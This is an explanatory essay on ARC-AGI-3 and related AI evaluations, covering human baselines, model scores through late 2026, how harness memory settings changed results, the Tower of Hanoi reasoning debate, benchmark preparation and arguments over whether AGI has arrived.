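ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Nobody told them that the games were related to AI. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game and typically spent about seven minutes. According to the technical report, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, including many that ARC Prize later dropped or revised.

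About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. At launch the baseline was the second-best player's number of actions, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave too much weight to luck. In one level, an early choice that the player couldn't judge could rule out the shortest solution. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, and the two changes together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

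When ARC Prize says, as it often does, that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. In its own figures for the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were complete solutions. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. Since the baseline leaves out people who didn't finish a level, an ordinary first-time player would score well below 100%.

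Forum commenter momom2 calls the contrast between people's 100% and the models' scores of under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their method to get a striking result. The criticism is partly fair, because the designers discarded games that people couldn't solve, then reported that people could solve the rest. But the choice of method can't explain most of the gap at launch. People finished 42% of the public games they tried, and even if they did much worse on the harder hidden games, they would have been far ahead of any model.

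### Scores from March to November 2026

ARC Prize compares models using its standard harness, the software that shows a model the task, stores its notes and passes on its actions. Every model gets the same short instruction that it is playing a game and its goal is to win. The model's reply carries over to the next turn, so the model has to write down anything it will need later.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on the standard harness |
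|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The launch score of 0.5% was close to zero. In a game with six levels, completing only the tutorial at human efficiency earns 1/21, or about 4.8%, so a model would score 0.5% by doing this in one game out of ten. Eight months later, the best model earned most of the available credit. The two July scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the October and November scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier given a slightly lower figure of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

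In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles with worked examples of each rule, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unexplained games. Having to find the evidence as well as interpret it seems to have made a large difference, though OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to the harness. Some models still show a similar gap. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the grid puzzles and 5.8% on the games.

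ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the September result depended on how long the model thought before each move. The model scored 62.7% at the maximum thinking setting, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low, but 35.2% with no extended thinking. The maximum setting also cost the least, at about $26,000 compared with $50,000 for no extended thinking, perhaps because a model that understands a game needs fewer turns to finish it. Even at that setting, each of the 55 games cost around $475, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

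The results of the ARC Prize 2026 competition came out on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, according to Faisal, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The winning programs are open source and run without an internet connection, so they can't use the commercial models in the table. Tufa Labs was already leading at the end of June, when ARC Prize (2026) described its entry as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running code. Its final score isn't directly comparable with the commercial models' scores, because competitors build their programs specially for ARC-AGI-3 and ARC Prize tests them on a different set of hidden games.

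Progress on the older grid puzzles was even faster. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% mark, which no team had reached in the previous two years.

### How the successful models played

On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In the game s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms by clicking controls. One of Astra's plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours and the other numbers for lengths. Another note listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. In a different game, it recorded the turn number, the player's position and facing direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

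Other models also take notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and compact. A grid has 4,096 cells, so a model that carried forward many old grids would soon run out of room. A model that instead writes down the few facts that matter and the rules by which they change can work out the result of a plan without trying it.

Astra went further when ARC Prize let it write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around. It added the rules of combat, then a model of how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. If a prediction is wrong, the player learns that the model needs revising, just as the walker in the earlier example learns something if the bar doesn't shrink.

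Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built this procedure into a harness called Schema. The model first decides which coloured cells belong together as objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how those properties change with each action, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a similar simulator in the previous year's work on board games, but it was given the rules, while the model in Schema has to infer them from play.

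ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several systems that use the same idea. One of them, Retrodict, makes no further moves based on a proposed rule until that rule can reproduce the whole recorded history of the game. The method is more interesting than the reported scores of 99% or more, because those scores cover only the public games, which the systems' designers could study in advance. ARC Prize demonstrated this problem by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

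The leading models tend either to work out a game's mechanics and then play about as efficiently as a person, or to fail to work them out and make no progress. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. With a harness designed around its own memory features, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. Blind searching doesn't explain that result, because it uses up actions quickly.

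A model may also recognise the mechanics from games it has practised. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes evidence from Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have guessed them from similar games. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two puzzles are too few to decide between these explanations, but the first didn't test exploration, because the model stated the rules before it had explored anything.

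### Popular games in two minutes

ARC-AGI-3 is deliberately narrow, with no language, no time pressure and no opponents that a player would recognise from life. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead propose testing AI on a sample of all the games that people might invent and enjoy, because people design games that use the skills they need elsewhere. As a first step, they took 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam and had a language model write simplified versions. They played each version and asked for corrections until it worked, which took about half an hour per game.

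The 106 human participants, recruited online, played ten games for two minutes each. Seven models played the same games. The models couldn't react in real time, so the software paused the game every second and let them plan the next second's key presses. The models also received a description of the game and could keep notes. The rules were therefore only partly hidden, although the description was short and left plenty to find out.

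The researchers set the median human score in each game at 100, and counted anything below 1 as 1. They then combined the games with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. The best model averaged 8.5. This doesn't mean that it was about a twelfth as good as people at everything. All the models got almost nowhere in 30% to 40% of the games, and in most of the others they reached 10% to 30% of the human score. A model that scored 30 in two-thirds of the games and 1 in the rest would have a geometric mean of

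30^(2/3) × 1^(1/3) ≈ 9.7

while its ordinary average would be about 20. The geometric mean keeps a few very high scores from dominating, but it makes complete failures count heavily.

To find out what made some games so hard, three annotators rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it demanded of seven abilities:

- visual processing
- coordination in space and time
- memory
- planning
- learning a world model
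- physical reasoning
- social reasoning.

A game's ratings make up its cognitive profile. The researchers then compared the models' scores on games that required a lot of each ability. The models did worst where games relied on memory, planning or learning a world model, all of which ARC-AGI-3 also requires. They came close to human scores only in games that depended heavily on a single ability, and their scores fell sharply as games required more abilities at once.

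These profiles describe the failures better than they explain them. A game that requires planning often requires memory too, so a model with a poor memory would also look like a poor planner. Slow reactions probably weren't the main problem, since the models did little better in puzzles and turn-based games where coordination hardly mattered. The models also took 12 to 18 times as long as people to get through two minutes of play.

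All seven models date from 2025, and the strongest included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their slightly newer successors still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but scores then rose rapidly, so 8.5% is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 could do. The researchers have kept 90 of the 100 games private, so newer models can still be tested on games they haven't seen.

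## When a model fails a new task, what has failed?

A model can fail a new task that it is able to do. The instructions may have been unclear, the model may have had too little time to think, the software running it may have deleted its notes, or the tester may have marked a good answer wrong. Psychologists separate competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does with it on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it doesn't assume a humanlike mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They think researchers look hard for models that perform well without being competent, like a student who cheats, but too rarely for competent models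 that perform badly, like a student who knows the subject but panics.

The way a tester asks a question can make a large difference to how well a model does. To find out whether a model knows English grammar, a tester can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. Checking probabilities often gives better results, because the model doesn't also have to understand a question about grammar. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) found similar gaps between more and less demanding tests of analogy and reflective reasoning. The gaps were largest in models with less training and fewer parameters. Hu and Frank compare this to testing children, who may understand something but fail a test of it because the test demands too many other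 skills.

It isn't always clear which of a task's demands are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Language models did well at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, which the models did badly without running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop. But counting through an unfamiliar order is much of what makes the puzzle new, so a model that can't do it has failed at something relevant.

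People can excuse almost any failure by imagining better conditions. An excuse deserves attention if a tester can check it by changing only the suspected cause and running the test again. Testers have done this most thoroughly with the harness for ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that come without instructions.

### One model, two harnesses

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same hidden games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with another harness, called the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $18,817.

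A language model has no memory between requests, so before each move it receives a record of the game so far. The two harnesses include different information in that record.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier screens, moves and replies | Kept until they exceed 175,000 characters, when the harness deletes the oldest | Kept until the record grows too long, when a summary replaces the older part |
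| Private reasoning before each move | Deleted after the move | Kept for later moves |
| Instructions | Invite the model to put notes in its replies | Don't mention notes |

Each screen has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters hold at most 42 screens. To keep a discovery for longer than that with the standard harness, a model must write it in a reply and copy it into later replies before the first copy disappears. Its reasons for a move disappear immediately unless it writes them down too.

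With the Adapter, the amount of thinking before each move made little difference. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including no extended thinking, while its scores on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. The finding that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels also comes from the Adapter.

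OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its researchers noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. The researchers turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old history instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

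The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 got its score on the hidden games with the standard harness. Neither score can be easily converted into the other. ARC Prize first described the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but its testing policy now describes them as harder than the set it uses for commercial models.

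OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, changed the parts one at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Yes | Deleted | 9.2% |
| Summarised | Yes | Deleted | 63.1% |
| Summarised | No | Deleted | 36.3% |
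| Summarised | No | Kept | 71.8% |

Summarising old turns instead of deleting them made the largest difference and raised the score in all four games. The smaller differences are unreliable because each average uses only one run per game, and two runs of the same game with the standard setup scored 58% and 18%. Lencevicius also chose games on which the two harnesses were already known to differ widely.

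A separate experiment by Lencevicius suggests why deletion hurts. The harness deleted a fact that a small OpenAI model had seen and would later need. When the model could look the fact up again, it answered correctly in all 200 trials. When it couldn't, it was right in 15, about as often as someone guessing among ten options. A player of an unexplained game can always look at a wall again, but may have to repeat an experiment from three levels earlier to see its result, if the game still allows it.

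### Is memory part of the intelligence?

ARC Prize had good reasons for using one plain harness. It gives every model the same conditions and keeps the harness designers' ingenuity out of the score. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to new games. The example doesn't quite show that, because neither game was among the three the researchers had used, and most people fail bp35 too. It does show that a harness can take a model from complete failure to near-perfect play without changing the model.

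ARC Prize also treats deciding what to write down as part of the test. The standard harness gives a model everything it needs to solve a game, and ARC Prize believes a future generally intelligent system should need nothing more. This view is reasonable, since intelligence tests for people often include memory tasks, and a good detective has to keep track of the clues. Models can also improve at this, since Claude Fable 5.2 later reached 81.2% on the standard harness.

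But the standard harness deletes reasoning that the model has already written, which is different from a person having a poor memory. The model is more like someone who wakes before every move with no memory of what they were thinking, and has only a transcript of the screen and of what they said aloud. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. The people who set the human baseline had no scratch pad, but they kept their memories between moves.

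Chollet set sensible limits on test setups in his July reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

The Schema harness has a model write and test a program of each game's rules. According to the announcement, as quoted by the forum user westurner, it scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with its memory restored. Unlike restoring the memory, which added no information about the games, Schema added a procedure for playing them. The people who wrote that procedure could study those same games, so they deserve some of the credit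 for the 57-point gain over restored memory.

The Adapter gives better evidence on whether Astra can work out the rules of an unexplained game, because neither harness contained the rules. The standard score is more useful for judging how well a model manages with only its own written notes.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In 2025, researchers had a similar argument about how much models had to write. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make longer by adding pieces. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes

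2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to about zero. As the puzzles approached that point, the models used fewer tokens for thinking, although they were well below their token limit. Telling them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

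Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, involves moving pairs of actors and agents across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but models were still marked wrong for not solving those versions. Lawsen also estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 13 disks would need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, the models usually wrote a correct one.

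The objection about River Crossing is right, and in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The output limit explains much less. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the failures begin well before the limit. He suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around the fortieth of 255, and saving space would not explain an illegal move. The program is weak evidence too, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could reproduce the code from memory.

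*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. The model still failed at about eight disks in Hanoi when it was asked for only a few moves at a time, so that output length was not a constraint. In solvable River Crossing puzzles, the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty, since the model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

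Small errors may account for much of the Hanoi collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, its chance of a perfect solution is

0.99^(2ⁿ − 1)

or 73% with five disks, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. The score collapses although the model is just as good at each move as before. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that an accumulation of small random errors fits the results on a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, provide some evidence against this explanation. They let a model make one move at a time and see the result, which didn't delay the collapse. At each size, the model seemed to settle into one pattern of play, which was either right or wrong.

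A different harness can prevent the errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the work into many small steps and checks each one. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

The models in the original experiment failed to carry out a long procedure reliably. That failure matters to anyone who wants a machine to keep accounts, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because the Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar puzzles in computing. Shojaee and colleagues also gave no human baseline for the puzzle, and many people would surely make a mistake when writing out 255 moves.

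### Compared with whom?

Critics of language models often compare them with an imagined person. A forum post called *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* claimed that AI had overtaken the average human. A commenter, jbash, who had spent hours with ChatGPT, disagreed and said it sometimes came across like a person with an IQ of about 83, but outside its "comfort zone" it seemed more like someone with profound brain damage. According to jbash, it could work through a chain of simple inferences and still reach an obviously wrong answer. A reply suggested giving the same tests to a person with an IQ of about 83.

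Another commenter knew people with low IQs and thought they found applying information to new situations hardest. The commenter said they might not know how to continue a familiar job if someone else had already done one step. The commenter had also asked ChatGPT three questions. It explained well how to make a peanut butter sandwich, wrote nonsense when adding 237 and 465, and gave vague laundry instructions that never mentioned opening the machine. Someone replied asking the commenter to put the same questions to those people by text chat and post the transcript, but no transcript followed.

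ChatGPT's failures were real, though nobody would expect a leading model to get that sum wrong today. Without the transcript, nobody could tell from those failures how it compared with people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. The claim that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games encourages this mistake. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's own records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

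A fair comparison gives people and models similar help. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. Only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Giving people and models identical information doesn't always make the comparison fair. ARC Prize gave both the same instructions and choice of actions, but people saw coloured pictures while the models received each screen as text. A person who had to play from a printed list of 4,096 cells would do much worse. The format probably wasn't decisive here, given Astra's score with the Adapter, but a tester can't assume that in advance.

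Readers also need to know who the human participants were and how hard they tried. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends training participants properly, paying them more and publishing each person's answers, so that readers can see the best and worst scores as well as the average. A claim about the competence of ordinary people needs a sample that includes those who gave up.

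### When a failure counts

How much a failure should count against general competence depends on how often a generally competent system would fail under the same conditions. The strength of the evidence is

P(fail | imitator) / P(fail | general)

Suppose an imitator fails a new game 95% of the time and a generally competent system fails 10% of the time (both figures are invented). The imitator is then 9.5 times as likely to fail. If the harness deletes so much that the competent system fails 60% of the time, the ratio drops to about 1.6, and a failure is only weak evidence that the system is an imitator.

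Human results on the same task can help explain a model's failure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on the game bp35, but 12 of the 14 people who tried it also failed, so the score is little evidence about whether the model has an ordinary person's competence. It also helps to test the model on a familiar version of the task with the same harness, instructions and thinking time, because a fault in any of these should lower both scores.

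Fascendini and colleagues removed the tricks from a set of riddles, and people did much better on these versions than the models did. The models' failures here come closer to being evidence against their general intelligence, but a tester still has to check whether extended reasoning would help them.

If removing an obstacle raises the score sharply, the obstacle explains most of the first result, as with Astra's memory. If the score changes little, the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, so the output limit doesn't explain that failure.

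## Does passing on new tasks show general intelligence?

A pass on a new task shows less once developers know what type of task to expect. A tester can keep every question secret, but developers can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. Suppose this raises an imitator's chance of passing from 0.10 to 0.80, while a generally competent system still passes with probability 0.90 (all invented figures). An observer who thought the two equally likely would then end at

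0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 53%

instead of 90%. A failure would still lower the observer's estimate to 33%, so a test of a familiar type can go on exposing weak systems after it has stopped identifying strong ones.

### Training for a type of task

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says that each ARC grid puzzle is unique, with the aim of making it impossible to prepare for any of them in advance. Developers can't prepare for a particular puzzle, but they can prepare for the puzzles as a group, because all of them use small coloured grids and draw on a limited stock of ideas, such as counting and symmetry. A developer can write software that turns the same ideas into new puzzles. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, relied heavily on artificial puzzles of this kind.

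NVARC also used test-time training, which adjusts the model to each puzzle before it answers. Each ARC puzzle has two or more worked examples (usually about three), which show an input grid and its correct output. The program makes extra examples from these, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping their colours, and briefly trains the model on them.

Practice doesn't automatically help. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes about 25 short training runs using between 1,000 and 97,113 tasks. The trained models solved between 1 and 3 of 18 test grids, compared with 2 for the original model. A test that small could easily miss a modest improvement, and a large company can afford far longer runs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an imitator's chance of passing rises to 0.80 as soon as someone generates enough puzzles.

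But a very narrow system can do surprisingly well on new tasks. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC puzzles. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed the three-player Turing test, is about 58,000 times larger. The tiny model learned from ARC puzzles and can't hold a conversation or solve an arithmetic word problem. Like the general game players that need their rules in a formal language, it can handle only new tasks of a particular type.

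Another program, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random numbers and learns only from that puzzle's examples. It solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and it can't have done so by imitating recorded answers, because it had none to imitate. Passing can therefore rule out imitation without showing whether the system can do anything else.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) separates training on a particular benchmark from general-purpose training. This is the right distinction, but outsiders can apply it only when they know how a developer trained its model, and they mostly don't know this for the leading commercial models.

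### How models solved ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, but language models made almost no progress for years.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, before release | 75.7% to 87.5% | – |
| Spring 2025 | o3, as released | 41% (low setting) | 3% |
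| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% |

OpenAI's o3 made the breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet called it "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He also said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and that the higher score took 172 times as much computing as the lower one.

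Chollet thought o3 solved puzzles by searching. In the account that Willison reproduces, the model tries many written chains of steps, backs out of those that fail, and uses what it learned in training to choose which to try next. One puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens and cost thousands of dollars.

The format suits this method because a solver can test a proposed rule on the worked examples before using it on the final grid. Jeremy Berman's 2024 system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write candidate rules as small programs, scored each on the examples, and had the model revise the best ones. It reached 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $29 a puzzle.

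In early 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a set of harder puzzles in the same format. The average person scored 60% on it, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. o3's fall from 87.5% on the old puzzles to 3% on the new ones compares different versions of the model. The released version scored only 41% on the old puzzles at its low setting, and at high settings it failed to respond or ran out of time on most tasks.

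Scores then rose by similar means. The winning competition program reached 24% in November 2025 at 20 cents a puzzle. The company Poetiq built a harness that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and refine its answers. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that high accuracy on the first two versions was now mainly an engineering problem, though they thought matching human efficiency still needed new ideas. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above the average person on ARC-AGI-2.

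It is unclear how much of this came from preparation, although Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently learned ARC's colours. Chollet and colleagues point out that preparation need not mean memorising answers. A model that can adapt a little will do well on hidden puzzles that are similar enough to the public ones it has practised on.

### Narrow tests or growing generality?

Sceptics say each test has turned out to be narrower than it looked. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, Buntz (2026) recalls that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 replaced grid puzzles with unexplained games in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the games. It should have done better on the games if its ARC-AGI-2 score had meant broad skill at new problems.

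But the starting scores are low partly because ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 tasks that ordinary people can do, and a model solves 800 of them. If the designer keeps only the other 200, the model starts the new test at zero, however capable it is. ARC Prize can produce a similar effect without rejecting individual tasks, by choosing a format that it knows current models handle badly. We would learn more from how hard the designer had to look for tasks the model couldn't solve than from the starting score.

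Optimists can point out that models have done well on each new ARC test sooner than on the last, but this can't settle the question, because it is what one would expect whether models were becoming more general or companies were learning to target each test sooner. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 16 months before a model passed 90%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after the test's launch, although only with a harness that preserved its reasoning. Chollet had said in February that it would take about a year, or less if companies targeted it as directly as they had ARC-AGI-2.

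A better check is to see what else improved along with the score. The table compares Astra with the previous OpenAI model, using ARC Prize's score for the games and OpenAI's figures for the other tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
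| DeepSWE (coding) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Astra's scores rose on science and professional tasks as well as on unexplained games, so OpenAI probably didn't train it only to play those games. But Astra doesn't seem to be more capable at everything, since its coding and life sciences scores did not improve. The gains outside games may not all be due to generality, because OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments".

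Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on broad indexes. TNW notes that both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led a different index, run by the research group Epoch AI, with 166 against its predecessor's 162. An index can hide a large gain in one ability by averaging it with tests on which models already score close to the maximum. But the 55-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 plainly did not mean a comparable gain in general ability.

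The real gain in generality seems clearest at the first step, with o3. Language models could barely solve ARC puzzles before it, and afterwards they could solve most of them. That is a new ability, even if preparation inflated the scores. It is much less clear how far the ability extends beyond the formats that developers have practised.

### Has artificial general intelligence arrived?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with general intelligence at about a human level, but people disagree about the details. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

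Brockman was more cautious in other remarks at the briefing, telling reporters that AGI had arrived gradually rather than all at once, and that it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, connects this view with Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does. Forlini also recalls that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. A score on games is mostly irrelevant under that definition.

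ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" on the same day, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra had just matched people's efficiency in ARC Prize's games, but those games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

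Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, took a similar position in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, and said the key question was how robust that ability was. He expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and better results on tasks where software can check the answer.

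In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this criterion, whether AGI has arrived depends partly on what tasks designers can think of. In the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, one poster predicted that whenever companies solved a version of his benchmark, Chollet would say they had gamed it and release another, perhaps for 25 years. Another replied that the aim is to keep making benchmarks until one measures reasoning well.

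The criterion is oddly demanding, because a single lasting weakness, like the one that made several models look for tricks in plain questions, could disqualify a machine that outperformed people at nearly everything else. People would fail the reverse test, because it is easy to create tasks that are simple for AI and hard for people. The criterion is useful for finding remaining gaps, but less useful for deciding whether a machine with a few gaps is generally intelligent.

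### Judging machines as people judge one another

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued months before Astra that general intelligence was already here. They point out that people can't see inside one another's heads, so they infer intelligence from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". No single test is decisive, but the evidence builds up. They think language models have already provided more evidence than anyone requires of a person.

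Success on several kinds of task is better evidence of general intelligence than success on one. It partly answers the worry about narrow tests, since a system trained only for grid puzzles will not also write proofs and explain a poem. But these successes count as separate evidence only if they have separate explanations, and very broad training could prepare a model for conversation, exams and puzzles alike.

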